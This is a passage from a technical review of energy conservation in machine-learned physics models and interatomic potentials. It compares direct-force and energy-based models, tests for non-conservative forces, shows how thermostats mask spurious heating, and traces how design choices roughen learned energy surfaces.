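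| Time | Trajectory mean squared error, plain | Trajectory mean squared error, Hamiltonian | Energy error, plain | Energy error, Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0000028 | 0.0000023 | 0.00099 | 0.00022 |
| 20 | 0.000014 | 0.0000089 | 0.0019 | 0.00022 |
| 50 | 0.00025 | 0.000055 | 0.0046 | 0.00022 |
| 100 | 0.0035 | 0.00022 | 0.0091 | 0.00022 |

At t = 10 the trajectory errors are nearly equal, but the plain network's energy error is already 4.6 times the Hamiltonian network's. It also grows almost in proportion to time, while the Hamiltonian network's levels off by t = 5. An energy test at t = 10 would have identified the model that was more accurate at t = 100, but a comparison of trajectory errors would not have. The exact ratios are uncertain because the plain network's energy error varied a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of about 85% of the mean at t = 100.

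The level of the plateau is also consistent with the error in the learned energy. After Kemunto and colleagues removed the constant offset, the learned and true energies differed by at most 0.0002 on a grid of states. That difference can therefore change by at most 0.0004 between two of those states, and the energy error levelled off at about half of that.

On orbits in three dimensions, however, both networks' energy errors grew throughout the test. The Hamiltonian network's error rose from 0.009 at t = 1 to 0.042 at t = 10 (about 1.6 orbits), and the plain network's rose from 0.039 to 0.33. *ATLAS-NN* (2026) reports small, bounded energy oscillations for Hamiltonian networks on the Hénon–Heiles system, which has two coordinates and can be chaotic, but the test covers only about three oscillations.

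The conflict with Gruver and colleagues probably comes from the number of coordinates. A pendulum has one, so a fixed learned energy confines it to a closed curve. After one swing it has visited every state it can reach, so its energy error cannot grow further. A chain of pendulums has many more states with the same learned energy, and it can keep reaching new ones where the gap between learned and true energy is different. This explanation is untested, and Kemunto and colleagues list chaotic and many-body systems as future work.

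Gruver and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence against assuming that a Hamiltonian network conserves the true energy. It gives less reason to avoid measuring the energy, because an energy test can be run without the true trajectory that their comparison requires.

### The diffusion-model rollouts and the choice of denominator

Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Is Not Physics*, report an apparently much larger gap between prediction and conservation. They trained a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise in stages, to produce the change in state over one time step. They then fed its output back in for 200-step rollouts and compared the standard deviation of the true energy along each rollout with that of the reference data.

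| System | Mean squared error of rollout | Energy spread, reference | Energy spread, model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projectile | 0.0018 | 0.000015 | 0.11 | 7,500 |
| Pendulum | 0.00034 | 0.00000063 | 0.023 | 36,000 |
| Spring | 0.0064 | 0.0000011 | 0.025 | 23,000 |

The ratios are of little use for judging the model. The reference energy should be exactly constant, and Bukowski and colleagues computed the projectile and the spring from exact formulas and the pendulum with a solver at a very tight tolerance, so the spread in the reference energy is numerical error. Recomputing and storing the same data with more digits would shrink that spread, which is the ratio's denominator, and the ratio could rise into the billions with no change in the model.

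The absolute spreads of 0.02 to 0.11 are more informative when compared with the pendulum's energy. If its starting states are evenly spread over the ranges that Bukowski and colleagues give, its average energy above rest is about 5, and a spread of 0.023 is about half a percent of that. But each rollout lasts only one time unit, or half a swing, and the standard deviation does not distinguish a steady trend from a bounded oscillation. A steady trend with this standard deviation would change the energy by about 0.08, or 1.6%, in that time, which would be a severe fault. A bounded oscillation with the same standard deviation might be tolerable.

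The energy error is also no larger than expected from the trajectory error. On the pendulum, a mean squared error of 0.00034 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.018 in the angle and angular velocity. Random errors of that size would shift the energy by roughly 0.1, several times the measured spread. The experiment is therefore consistent with Gruver and colleagues' finding that the two errors are correlated, and it is weak evidence for the claim in the paper's title.

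Bukowski and colleagues also tried to prevent the error by nudging each step towards a constant value of a learned energy. The learned energy had a squared correlation of at least 0.9999 with the true one, but a value of 0.9999 still leaves a typical discrepancy of 1% of the variation in energy between trajectories, or about 0.03 for the pendulum. So even if the learned energy were perfectly conserved, the spread could be as large as the one they measured. The figures are rough in any case, because the study was a university course project with one training run per condition.

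Dividing by the total energy creates a different problem. Lahouari, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *MolCryst-MLIPs*, tested potentials for nine molecular crystals over 25 picoseconds and reported

$$\Delta E=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{|E_k-E(0)|}{|E(0)|},$$

with values around 10⁻⁷. The zero of potential energy is arbitrary, and adding a constant to it changes no force. If the energy is −5 electronvolts per atom, 10⁻⁷ means 0.0005 meV per atom. If the zero is set so that the same state has −500, it means 0.05 meV. The absolute value also combines drift with fluctuation and removes the sign, so the formula gives no heating rate.

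A better denominator is an energy that matters to the motion and does not depend on the choice of zero. For atoms, that can be the mean kinetic energy, which is about 39 meV per atom at room temperature. *UBio-MolFM* reports its drift as 0.4% of the kinetic energy per nanosecond. For a pendulum or a spring, the energy above the resting state works. The reference solution's error should appear separately, as the smallest energy change the test could detect. Kemunto and colleagues report it as 5 × 10⁻¹¹ at t = 100, far below the error of either network.

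## Conservative forces and the work done around a closed loop

Learned forces that depend only on positions cannot act like the spring's negative friction, but they can still create energy. Suppose the atoms leave some arrangement and return to it by a different route. If the forces add more energy on the way out than they remove on the way back, the atoms return with more kinetic energy than they started with, and they can gain more by repeating the loop. This cannot happen with conservative forces, which do zero net work around any closed loop.

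### Three equivalent conditions

Write **r** for the list of all 3N position coordinates and **F**(**r**) for the list of forces along them. The forces are conservative if they are the negative gradient of one energy function V. Two other conditions amount to the same thing:

$$\mathbf F=-\nabla V,\qquad \oint \mathbf F\cdot d\mathbf r=0,\qquad \frac{\partial F_a}{\partial r_b}=\frac{\partial F_b}{\partial r_a}.$$

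The middle condition is that the forces do zero total work around every closed path. The right-hand condition is that the Jacobian **J**, the table of derivatives J_ab = ∂F_a/∂r_b, is symmetric, so nudging coordinate b changes the force along a by as much as nudging a changes the force along b.

If a force has a potential energy V, the work it does between two points is the drop in V, which is zero when the path ends where it began. Conversely, if the work around every closed path is zero, the work between two points doesn't depend on the route, so V can be defined as minus the work done from a fixed starting point. When V exists, the entries of the force's Jacobian **J** are minus the second derivatives of V, which don't depend on the order of differentiation, so **J** is symmetric.

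A small loop shows how asymmetry turns into work. Move the atoms by a small displacement **a**, then by **b**, then undo **a** and then **b**. To leading order the work is

$$W = \mathbf b\cdot \mathbf J\mathbf a-\mathbf a\cdot \mathbf J\mathbf b,$$

which vanishes for all choices of **a** and **b** only if **J** is symmetric. A large loop can be filled in with many such small ones, and their contributions add up to the work around the large one.

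A symmetric Jacobian guarantees that a force is conservative only on a simply connected domain, where every loop can shrink to a point without leaving the domain. Most simulations of liquids use a periodic box, which is not simply connected. An atom that leaves through one face of the box re-enters through the opposite face. A constant force on that atom has a Jacobian of zero, which is symmetric, but carrying the atom once across the box returns it to its starting place and does work equal to the force times the box length. A Jacobian test would miss this fault, but computing the work around a loop that crosses the box would reveal it.

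### Why some models predict forces directly

A model that outputs an energy and differentiates it to get forces is automatically conservative, as long as the energy is smooth. Differentiating requires a backward pass through the network's operations, which Bigi and colleagues, in their study of water, estimate takes between one and two times as much computation as the forward pass. Direct-force models skip the backward pass, so they run simulations two to three times as fast. They also train about three times as fast, because fitting forces that are already derivatives requires differentiating a second time.

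For a box of 64 water molecules on one graphics processor, an energy-based model took 19.4 milliseconds per step and its direct-force version took 8.6. But the choice of architecture can affect speed far more. Equiformer, a direct-force model, took 1,580 milliseconds on the same box, while MACE, an energy-based model, took 27.

Forces that a model predicts directly can be conservative. The reference forces are conservative, so a perfect fit to them would be too, but the architecture does not guarantee it. It also does not guarantee that the forces on an isolated system add up to zero, so a simulated system could start drifting through space. Subtracting the average force at each step easily corrects this, but there is no similar correction for the work done around a closed loop.

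### Four tests

Calculating the work around a closed loop requires only a path and the model's forces along it. The researcher adds up force times displacement over many short segments, then repeats the sum with shorter segments to check that the result isn't a rounding or spacing error. Bigi and colleagues rotated and deformed one molecule in liquid water, keeping all the other atoms fixed, and brought it back to its starting position. The work was zero to within machine precision for energy-based models, but between −410 and +132 millielectronvolts (meV) for four direct-force models. The thermal energy k_BT at room temperature is about 26 meV. The sign of the work alone is not informative because it flips when the direction of travel is reversed.

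**A bond stretch** compares the force with the slope of the energy output. *MLIP Arena* (2025), a public benchmark for interatomic potentials, places two atoms of the same element in a vacuum and varies their distance r in steps of 0.01 Å. Its conservation deviation is

$$\left\langle\,\left|\,F_r+\frac{dE}{dr}\,\right|\,\right\rangle,$$

where F_r is the force along the bond, the angle brackets are an average over distances, and the derivative comes from differences between neighbouring energies. MatterSim, an energy-based model, scores 0.013 eV/Å and the direct-force model ORB-v2 scores 9.8.

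A bond stretch cannot show that a model's forces are non-conservative, because any force along a single line is the slope of some energy. This measure can only show that the forces disagree with the model's own energy output. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, add that a stretch along the bond cannot detect faults in the forces perpendicular to it. SevenNet has the worst score in the *MLIP Arena* comparison, 34.0, even though it derives its forces from an energy and gave zero loop work in the water study. The scan begins at less than half a normal bond length, where a learned energy can be very steep or uneven, so SevenNet's score probably reflects that region. *From Evaluation to Design* (2026) reports that energy-derived forces can also fail to conserve energy when the energy surface is not smooth.

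**The Jacobian asymmetry ratio**, λ, measures the fault in all directions at one arrangement of the atoms. Bigi and colleagues define it as

$$\lambda=\frac{\lVert \mathbf J_{\rm anti}\rVert}{\lVert \mathbf J\rVert},\qquad \mathbf J_{\rm anti}=\tfrac12\left(\mathbf J-\mathbf J^{\top}\right),$$

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. It is 0 for conservative forces and 1 for forces with no conservative part at the tested arrangement. A large matrix of independent random numbers would give about 0.7.

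Computing the whole Jacobian takes 3N differentiations, or 576 for the box of 64 water molecules. Hänseroth and Dreßler avoid most of this work by choosing random pairs of directions **a** and **b** and evaluating the small-loop expression above, which takes a number of evaluations that doesn't grow with the number of atoms. They also use a version that displaces one coordinate and measures the force along another, then swaps the two. Both are part of a set of tests they ran on 64 potentials.

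Measuring **drift in a constant-energy simulation** takes the most computation, typically tens of thousands of force evaluations, but it shows the harm from non-conservative forces directly. A direct-force model doesn't derive its forces from a potential energy, so Bigi and colleagues tracked the kinetic temperature, the kinetic energy rescaled into degrees. In an equilibrated liquid, it should fluctuate around a fixed value.

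### The water experiments

Bigi and colleagues trained a neural network architecture called PET on reference calculations for liquid water. One version derives its forces from an energy, another outputs them directly, and a hybrid does both. They also trained SOAP-BPNN, an older and less accurate architecture, in a version that derives its forces and one that outputs them directly. The table gives mean absolute errors on held-out structures for models trained on both energies and forces.

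| Model | Energy error (meV per atom) | Force error (meV/Å) |
|---|---|---|
| PET, energy-based | 0.55 | 19.4 |
| PET, direct-force | 1.42 | 24.8 |
| PET hybrid, energy-based output | 0.59 | 20.2 |
| PET hybrid, direct output | 0.59 | 26.7 |
| SOAP-BPNN, energy-based | 1.38 | 41.4 |
| SOAP-BPNN, direct-force | 3.20 | 111.9 |

In constant-energy simulations, the direct-force PET model heated the water at about 7 degrees per picosecond. ORB, a general-purpose model, heated it ten times as fast. ORB had not been trained on this water dataset, so the comparison with PET is unfair, but neither had MACE or SevenNet, and their temperatures stayed level.

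Larger force errors don't explain the heating. The energy-based SOAP-BPNN model has a force error of 41.4 meV/Å, well above the 24.8 meV/Å of direct-force PET, but its temperature was also stable. The results for water were similar to those for graphene, amorphous carbon and aluminium, where ORB and Equiformer both gained kinetic energy and the energy-based models did not.

The cheaper tests do less well at ranking the direct-force models:

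| Direct-force model | λ | Work around the loop (meV) | Heating in a constant-energy run |
|---|---|---|---|
| PET | 0.004 | 132 | 7 degrees per picosecond |
| ORB | 0.015 | 15 | about 70 degrees per picosecond |
| Equiformer | 0.017 | −241 | similar to PET |
| SOAP-BPNN | 0.032 | −410 | far faster than the others |

Bigi and colleagues describe the relation between λ and stability as qualitative, which seems right. The model with the lowest λ heats slowly and the one with the highest heats very fast, but ORB and Equiformer have nearly the same λ and their heating rates differ by a factor of about ten. The work around the single loop is a worse guide, since ORB has the least and heats much faster than PET. (The Equiformer loop used a larger version of the model than the simulations did.) Either test can show that forces are non-conservative, but neither gives a reliable estimate of the drift.

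### Why so small a λ does so much harm

A λ as small as 0.004 can understate the harm done by the asymmetric part of the Jacobian. At that value, the asymmetric part contributes only 16 millionths of the Jacobian's squared size, but λ divides by the size of the whole Jacobian, most of which comes from stiff chemical bonds. A conservative bond returns all the energy put into it, however stiff it is, so its stiffness lowers λ without making the asymmetric part any less harmful.

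Bigi and colleagues also computed the ratio separately for each pair of atoms. The Jacobian shrinks faster with distance than its asymmetric part does. The two become comparable at around 6 Å, and the ratio approaches 1 for distant pairs. These weak, long-range forces matter most in slow collective motion, which many simulations are run to study, so the relative asymmetry is largest in that motion.

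Force errors also accumulate over time. Warming water by 7 degrees takes about 2 meV per atom, using the earlier figure of 0.26 meV per degree. At room temperature, atoms in water move at nearly 20 Å per picosecond on average, so a force error of 25 meV/Å that always pointed along the motion would add more than 400 meV per atom per picosecond. The measured heating is less than half a percent of that, so a constant-energy simulation would be useless even if almost all of the error canceled.

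The atoms heat up, even though the same loop run backwards would cool them, probably because energy gains compound. A motion that goes round the loop in the direction that adds energy grows and gains more on each turn, while a motion in the opposite direction shrinks and has less energy left to lose.

### How a thermostat hides the fault

A Langevin thermostat applies friction and random kicks to each atom separately, with a time constant τ that sets how quickly it acts. The temperature then settles where the thermostat removes energy as fast as the forces add it. For atoms that vibrate roughly like springs, this happens at an excess of about

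$$\Delta T \approx (\text{heating rate})\times\tau .$$

For direct-force PET, a heating rate of 7 degrees per picosecond and a time constant τ of 1 picosecond give an estimated excess of 7 degrees. Bigi and colleagues measured 12.8 degrees. This crude estimate is within about a factor of two of the measured excess for both PET and ORB at all three time constants they tried. Shortening τ brings the average temperature closer to the target but doesn't improve the forces.

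The table gives the average deviation, in kelvin, from the target temperature of 300 kelvin. The last row is for a global thermostat, which multiplies all velocities by the same factor and so disturbs the motion much less.

| Thermostat and τ | PET direct: all atoms | PET direct: hydrogen | PET direct: oxygen | ORB: all atoms | ORB: hydrogen | ORB: oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langevin, 1,000 fs | 12.8 | 11.2 | 16.2 | 51.0 | 60.4 | 33 |
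| Langevin, 100 fs | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 5.9 | 0.9 |
| Langevin, 10 fs | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Global, 10 fs | 0.3 | −4.4 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 36.2 | −70 |

With the global thermostat, both models had an average temperature within about a degree of the target. But in the ORB simulation, the hydrogen atoms were at 336 kelvin and the oxygen atoms in the same molecules were at 230, when in equilibrium all atoms should have the same temperature. The thermostat's single scaling factor can correct the average, but it cannot move energy from the hydrogen to the oxygen as fast as the forces drive their temperatures apart. With the energy-based PET model, the same thermostat kept both elements within about a degree of 300 kelvin.

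The strong Langevin thermostat avoids this problem, but its friction on every atom slows diffusion. Bigi and colleagues found that diffusion fell by a factor of about 1.5 at a τ of 100 femtoseconds and about 5 at 10 femtoseconds, which makes any measurement of it wrong. The simulation also explores new arrangements more slowly, so it must run for longer, and a fivefold slowdown more than cancels the speed gained by skipping the differentiation.

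They also tried a more selective thermostat, which other researchers had designed to control fast vibrations and barely affect slow motion. It had handled integration errors well in an ordinary water model, but the temperature rose to 524 kelvin with direct-force PET and to 1,182 kelvin with ORB. This fits the finding that the fault is relatively worst in slow motion.

Forcing the total energy to stay constant doesn't solve the problem either. When Bigi and colleagues did this by rescaling the velocities at every step, the run was stable, but hydrogen and oxygen again had different temperatures. A flat energy curve is therefore not evidence of sound forces if the code rescales velocities to produce it.

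A researcher who has to use a thermostat can still check for non-conservative forces. Simulation software can keep a running total of the heat that the thermostat adds or removes. The system's energy minus the net heat added should stay constant, and any steady rise is energy that the forces have created. Comparing the temperatures of atoms of different elements is a useful second check that takes almost no extra effort.

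### Correcting the forces every eight steps

Bigi and colleagues recommend keeping the direct forces but correcting them regularly with conservative ones. The method, multiple time stepping, is an older technique for combining cheap forces that change quickly with expensive ones that change slowly. Let **F**_D be the direct forces, **F**_C the conservative forces from the same hybrid model, h the time step and M the number of steps between corrections. One cycle goes as follows:

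1. Change the momenta by ½Mh(**F**_C − **F**_D).
2. Take M ordinary velocity Verlet steps using only **F**_D.
3. Compute both forces at the new positions and repeat the change in step 1.

With M = 1, the direct forces cancel and the method becomes velocity Verlet with conservative forces. With a larger M, the method relies on the difference between the two forces changing little over a cycle.

At M = 8, the constant-energy simulations of water were stable. With the global thermostat, the temperatures of hydrogen and oxygen were both within 0.1 degrees of the target, and the structure of the liquid matched that of a fully conservative run. The simulation took 1.18 times as long as one with direct forces alone, compared with 1.92 times for conservative forces at every step. At M = 16, the temperature drifted strongly because the corrections resonated with the fast vibrations, which is a failure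 of the integrator. M = 16 would only reduce the relative run time from 1.18 to 1.04, so there is little reason to risk it.

### The case for direct forces

Direct forces are also useful in training. Bigi and colleagues first trained a model to predict forces directly, then fine-tuned its energy output so that the energy's slope matched the reference forces. The model became as accurate as an energy-based model trained from scratch, in about a third of the total training time. It can supply both direct and energy-derived forces, which the eight-step correction requires.

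A model with enough data might learn conservation without a built-in energy. Eissler, Korjakow and colleagues (2026), in *How simple can you go?*, tested this with MD-ET, a nearly standard transformer trained on about 30 million molecular structures. It outputs forces directly and has to learn from examples that rotating a molecule rotates its forces. Its held-out force error was 29.9 meV/Å, compared with 42.5 meV/Å for PaiNN, a network with the rotation rule built in.

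Eissler and colleagues then ran constant-energy simulations of the eight straight-chain alkanes from methane to octane. Some of the small molecules nearly conserved energy, but the larger ones tended to gain it, and their motion grew until the simulation failed. Computing the forces in double precision kept six of the eight stable. All eight were stable when they also applied a random rotation to the molecule before each force evaluation and rotated the forces back afterwards.

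The random rotations help because MD-ET has a slight directional bias that would otherwise push the same way at every step. Rotating makes the bias random, so most of it cancels. But double precision is slower on most graphics processors, so the fix loses some of the speed that is the reason for predicting forces directly. The fix also failed for many other molecules.

The larger molecules did not have a larger λ, and on the dataset used for training their λ was slightly lower. Eissler and colleagues suggest that large molecules are more sensitive to accumulated error. This is another reason not to treat λ as a prediction of drift.

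Eissler and colleagues' results with a thermostat are more favourable than those for water. They simulated octane for a nanosecond with a gentle global thermostat and got almost the same vibrational spectrum as with an energy-based model. In a 50-nanosecond simulation of alanine dipeptide, a small molecule often used in tests, they found no significant difference between MD-ET and a version with energy-derived forces. So non-conservative forces can be harmless for some purposes, if the energy drift is slow enough. But octane was in the training data, and two small molecules are weak evidence about a liquid or a protein. They also doubt that models can learn conservation consistently enough for large systems without further advances.

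### Has scale narrowed the gap?

Energy conservation should improve somewhat with more data and bigger networks, because both reduce a model's force error. The reference forces are conservative, so the non-conservative part of the model can be no larger than that error. But training doesn't target this part specifically. A network can learn about rotations from rotated copies of its training structures, because the right answer for each copy is known. Conservation is a relation between derivatives, so it can't be taught with transformed copies. A structure of 30 atoms has 4,005 pairs of Jacobian entries that must match, and checking them during training would take too much computation.

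The best recent evidence comes from *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a PET model with 730 million parameters on three large materials datasets, starting with direct forces and then fine-tuning on conservative ones. Its direct forces did surprisingly well on a standard materials benchmark compared with earlier direct-force models, but they preserved symmetry less well than its conservative forces when the researchers relaxed 256,963 crystal structures to low-energy arrangements. At a tolerance of 0.01 Å, 70% of the structures kept their original symmetry with conservative forces and 16% with direct forces. At 0.1 Å, the figures were 88% and 81%, so most of the distortions were tiny. Calculations of crystal vibrations, which depend on the Jacobian itself, often differed significantly between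 the two kinds of force.

Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues conclude that direct-force models often perform worse in practice than conservative ones, even when their test errors are equal or lower. They recommend using direct forces mainly for pre-training or in combination with conservative forces. Their study focuses on static calculations, so it does not show whether heating has slowed. One of the field's central open questions, according to Ananth and Yue, is whether training at scale is enough without built-in constraints.

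Scale may also help least on structures unlike the training data, where it is most needed. *MLIP Arena* includes constant-energy runs of 5 picoseconds that start from structures in each model's own training set. With ORB and Equiformer, the structures became steadily less like the training data during the run, and the energy error grew as they did. Energy-based models showed little of either trend. Spurious heating can therefore carry a direct-force model toward structures for which its forces are less accurate.

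Conservative forces are becoming easier to compute. *Implicit Machine Learning Force Fields Accelerate Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (Maeß, Werner and colleagues, 2026) replaces a stack of network layers with one layer that is applied repeatedly until its output stops changing. Atoms barely move in one time step, so the result from the previous step is a good starting guess for the next, and one or two applications are usually enough. Compared with ordinary models of equal force accuracy, this cut computation and memory by a factor of two to five while still deriving the forces from an energy. The saving is as large as the one that direct forces offer, and it doesn't require giving up conservation. A direct-force model could presumably reuse its previous results too, so it might keep its relative advantage from skipping the differentiation.

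## Why forces derived from an energy can still drift

Even when forces come from an energy, the integrator miscalculates the work they do if they change sharply within one time step. Conservation therefore requires both that the forces come from an energy and that the learned energy vary smoothly enough for the step size.

### The drift bound

For velocity Verlet with a time step Δt, Hairer, Lubich and Wanner (2003), in *Geometric numerical integration*, proved that the total energy E satisfies

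$$|E(T)-E(0)|\le C\,\Delta t^2 + C_N\,\Delta t^N\,T \qquad\text{for } 0\le T\le \Delta t^{-N}.$$

Here T is the simulated time, N is a positive whole number, and the constants C and C_N do not depend on T or Δt. The first term allows a fluctuation that does not grow with time, and the second allows a drift proportional to time. C_N depends on the size of the energy function's derivatives, up to order N + 1, in the region the simulation visits.

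If all the derivatives are bounded, the inequality holds for every N. With N = 6, for example, halving the step divides the drift term by 64. If only the low-order derivatives exist, the bound holds only for small N, so the drift may shrink only slowly as the step is shortened. If the derivatives exist but are very large, C_N is very large too.

The proof uses the shadow Hamiltonian, the altered energy that velocity Verlet almost conserves. For one particle of unit mass with potential energy V(x), it begins

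$$\tilde H = H + \Delta t^2\left(\tfrac{1}{12}V''(x)\,v^2-\tfrac{1}{24}V'(x)^2\right)+\dots$$

and later terms contain higher derivatives. If the series stops at a suitable point, one step changes its value by an amount of order Δt^(N+1), and T/Δt steps add up to the drift term. The gap between the altered energy and the true one gives the fluctuation term. Where V'' jumps, the altered energy jumps too, so the integrator no longer has one smooth function to conserve.

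At practical step sizes the theorem is only a guide. It is informative when Δt times the highest vibration frequency ω is small, but Hairer and colleagues note that molecular dynamics routinely uses values around ½, where their analysis no longer applies. A carbon–hydrogen bond vibrates about 90 times per picosecond, which gives ωΔt ≈ 0.57 for a one-femtosecond step. *Challenges in Geometric Numerical Integration* describes long-run behaviour in strongly nonlinear vibrating systems as a big remaining challenge. Cottrell and Tupper found that a random process describes the long-run drift of ordinary molecular dynamics well. A little drift is therefore weak evidence against a learned energy, unless a smooth potential drifts less at the same step size.

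### What a jump does to the energy

Suppose the learned energy jumps by J when the atoms cross some boundary. Differentiating the energy gives its slope on either side but misses the jump, so the atoms cross without changing speed and the total energy changes by J. Crossing back at the same place would undo the change, but J usually varies along the boundary. If the atoms cross where the jump is J_A and return where it is J_B, the computed forces do work J_A − J_B around a closed loop, so they are not conservative.

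A jump in the force does less harm. Velocity Verlet in effect computes the work over a step from the average of the forces at the start and end of the step. If the force jumps by f during the step, the integrator counts half of the jump, wherever in the step it occurs. The error in the work is therefore at most half of f times the distance moved. For a jump of 0.1 eV/Å and a movement of 0.02 Å, this is at most 1 meV per crossing, and its sign varies between crossings.

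| Fault in the learned energy | Energy error per crossing | Effect of a shorter step |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in the energy | The size of the jump | None |
| Jump in the force | Up to ½ × force jump × distance moved | Falls in proportion to the step |
| Smooth but very steep change in the force | Like a force jump if one step spans the change | Falls quickly once several steps span the change |

### Four design choices that make the energy rough

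Most interatomic potentials compute each atom's energy from its neighbours within a cutoff distance, often 5 or 6 Å. In *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025) identified four choices in this computation that can break energy conservation.

One cause of drift is a cap on the number of neighbours. To save time and memory, some models keep only the nearest 30 or so neighbours of each atom. When two atoms swap places across that limit, one drops out of the calculation and the other enters at full strength, so the energy jumps.

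An atom that crosses the cutoff distance also causes a jump, unless its influence has already faded to zero. Many models therefore multiply that influence by an envelope function. With x as the distance divided by the cutoff, a typical envelope is

$$p(x)=1-10x^3+15x^4-6x^5,$$

whose value and first two derivatives are zero at x = 1. The third derivative still jumps, so even with this envelope the drift bound holds only for a low N.

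Projecting onto a coarse grid causes a less obvious problem. Some networks describe an atom's surroundings with spherical harmonics, which are smooth waves on a sphere, and convert them to values at grid points to apply a nonlinear function. That function creates finer detail than the grid can represent, and the resulting error changes as the surroundings rotate.

The last choice is the number of radial basis functions, the overlapping bumps that turn each distance into a list of numbers for the network. With 512 bumps across 6 Å, neighbouring bumps are about 0.012 Å apart. An iron atom at room temperature moves about 0.018 Å in a five-femtosecond timestep, so the network can represent changes in force over distances too short for the integrator to resolve.

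### Equal test errors, different drift

Fu, Wood and colleagues built a potential called eSEN that avoids all four problems, then trained versions of it with one choice changed at a time. They ran 81 constant-energy simulations of metals (27 transition metals with one atom missing, each at three temperatures up to the melting point) and 7 of organic molecules larger than any in the training data. Each simulation lasted 100 picoseconds.

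The time step was 5 femtoseconds for the metals and 1 femtosecond for the molecules, as in the quantum-mechanical simulations that supplied the starting structures. If those steps suit the true energy surface but a model fails with them, the model's energy surface is probably rougher than the true one.

| Version of eSEN | Energy error, molecules (meV per atom) | Force error, molecules (meV/Å) | Conserves energy, molecules | Conserves energy, metals |
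|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 10 basis functions | 0.23 | 6.36 | yes | yes |
| No envelope | 0.23 | 6.33 | no | no |
| At most 30 neighbours | 0.24 | 6.52 | no | no |
| 512 basis functions | 0.19 | 5.40 | yes | no |
| Bessel instead of Gaussian basis functions | 0.20 | 5.54 | yes | yes |
| Direct forces | 0.56 | 10.98 | no | no |

A model with lower test error can be worse at conserving energy. Removing the envelope slightly lowered the force error but broke energy conservation. The version with the coarsest grid had an energy error of 0.26 on molecules, against 0.33 for the finest, but a finer grid reduced the drift.

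The version with 512 basis functions conserved energy for molecules but not for metals, so a design that allows a rough energy surface does not always produce one. Drift also depends on the training data and the step size.

### Smooth neighbour limits and a bond-stretching test

A cap on neighbours is useful enough that researchers have looked for a smooth version. *From Evaluation to Design* replaces the exact ranking of neighbours with a soft one. If d_j is the distance to neighbour j, its rank is

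$$R_j=\sum_k \sigma\!\left(\frac{d_j-d_k}{d_0}\right),$$

where σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and d₀ is 0.2 Å. A neighbour's weight fades to zero as its rank approaches 30, so it has no influence left when it drops out.

The same paper proposes a cheaper test than a long simulation. It pulls a molecule apart along one bond, with both fragments held rigid, and compares the model's forces with DFT forces at 100 separations. Let ΔF be the difference between the forces at a given displacement α and those at the lowest-energy point of the scan. The force smoothness deviation is

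$$\mathrm{FSD}=\max_\alpha\left|\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log\frac{\lVert\Delta\mathbf F_{\rm model}\rVert^2}{\lVert\Delta\mathbf F_{\rm DFT}\rVert^2}\right|.$$

A spurious bump in the energy gives a high value. Forces that are 10% too strong everywhere give zero, because a constant factor disappears on differentiation.

The drift figures below come from 100-picosecond simulations of the seven molecules that Fu, Wood and colleagues used. The first five rows show versions of one network.

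| Model | Force error (meV/Å) | Energy drift (meV per atom) | FSD (per Å) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard neighbour limit | 3.01 | 19.10 | 105 |
| Smooth limit | 3.02 | 0.678 | 97.4 |
| Smooth limit, small network | 6.63 | 0.640 | 80.2 |
| Smooth limit, extra smoothing | 2.94 | 0.708 | 43.2 |
| Direct forces | 4.22 | 260,000 | 71.8 |
| MACE | 14.3 | 0.691 | 62.1 |
| GemNet-T | 7.11 | 110.6 | 33.8 |

Making the limit smooth cut the drift by a factor of 28 and left the force error unchanged. *From Evaluation to Design* attributes the values near 0.7 to the integrator's first step, so they are probably not drift. The runs start from relaxed structures, where all the vibrational energy is kinetic, and the total energy shifts by an amount of order Δt² once the atoms move. At 500 kelvin, carbon–hydrogen stretching alone would contribute about 0.4 meV per atom if half the atoms are hydrogen. Differences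 between 0.64 and 0.71 therefore can't be used to rank the models.

The smoothness measure cannot replace a drift test. GemNet-T has the best smoothness score in the table but a large drift. The direct-force network scores better than its energy-based counterpart with the smooth limit, but a bond scan cannot detect the direct-force network's fault.

The measure seems to predict sudden failures when bonds break. In thermostatted simulations of three versions of one network at 2,000 kelvin, the largest temperature jump within 10 femtoseconds averaged 9,734 degrees for the version with an FSD of 97.4, 1,904 for the one with 76.3 and 490 for the one with 43.2. At 5,000 kelvin, the jumps for the last two were almost equal. This is not much evidence, but the scan took about 40 minutes of computing and the simulations about 40 hours, so the scan is a reasonable early check.

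*Smooth Dynamic Cutoffs for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Han, Cong and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar soft ranking to give each atom its own cutoff distance, and proves that the resulting energy is twice differentiable. Four architectures showed no systematic drift in 100-picosecond simulations of a carbon nanotube and of a battery material at 3,000 kelvin, chosen to make atoms' neighbours change often. The method cut memory use by up to a factor of 2.26. Force errors usually rose by a few meV/Å, but for one model and molecule they rose from 18 to 77 meV/Å.

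*MCSA* (2026), which combines several cutoffs with smooth envelopes, reports a stable 100-picosecond run on the same set of metals, but the test was milder and so less informative. It ran at 300 kelvin with a step of 0.5 femtoseconds, a tenth of the step in the eSEN tests, which would make the fluctuation term a hundred times smaller for the same energy surface.

Smoothing can also make forces less accurate. *Conservative adaptive-precision interatomic potentials* (Immel, Drautz and Sutmann, 2025) blends a fast potential with a precise one, using a weight λ that depends on the atoms' surroundings. Differentiating the blended energy produces an extra force term proportional to the slope of λ and to the energy difference between the two potentials. Leaving out this term brought the forces closer to those of the precise potential, but the simulation no longer conserved energy.

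### Does passing the test make test error more useful?

Phonons, the collective vibrations of a crystal, depend on the second derivatives of the energy, and heat conduction depends on the third derivatives as well. A drift test is also sensitive to high derivatives, so a link between drift and these properties is plausible. Fu, Wood and colleagues report that among models that conserve energy, lower test error on energy correlates with better predictions of vibrational entropy and heat conduction. The correlation is much weaker when they include models that don't conserve energy. They suggest that developers could rely on test error once a model has passed the drift test.

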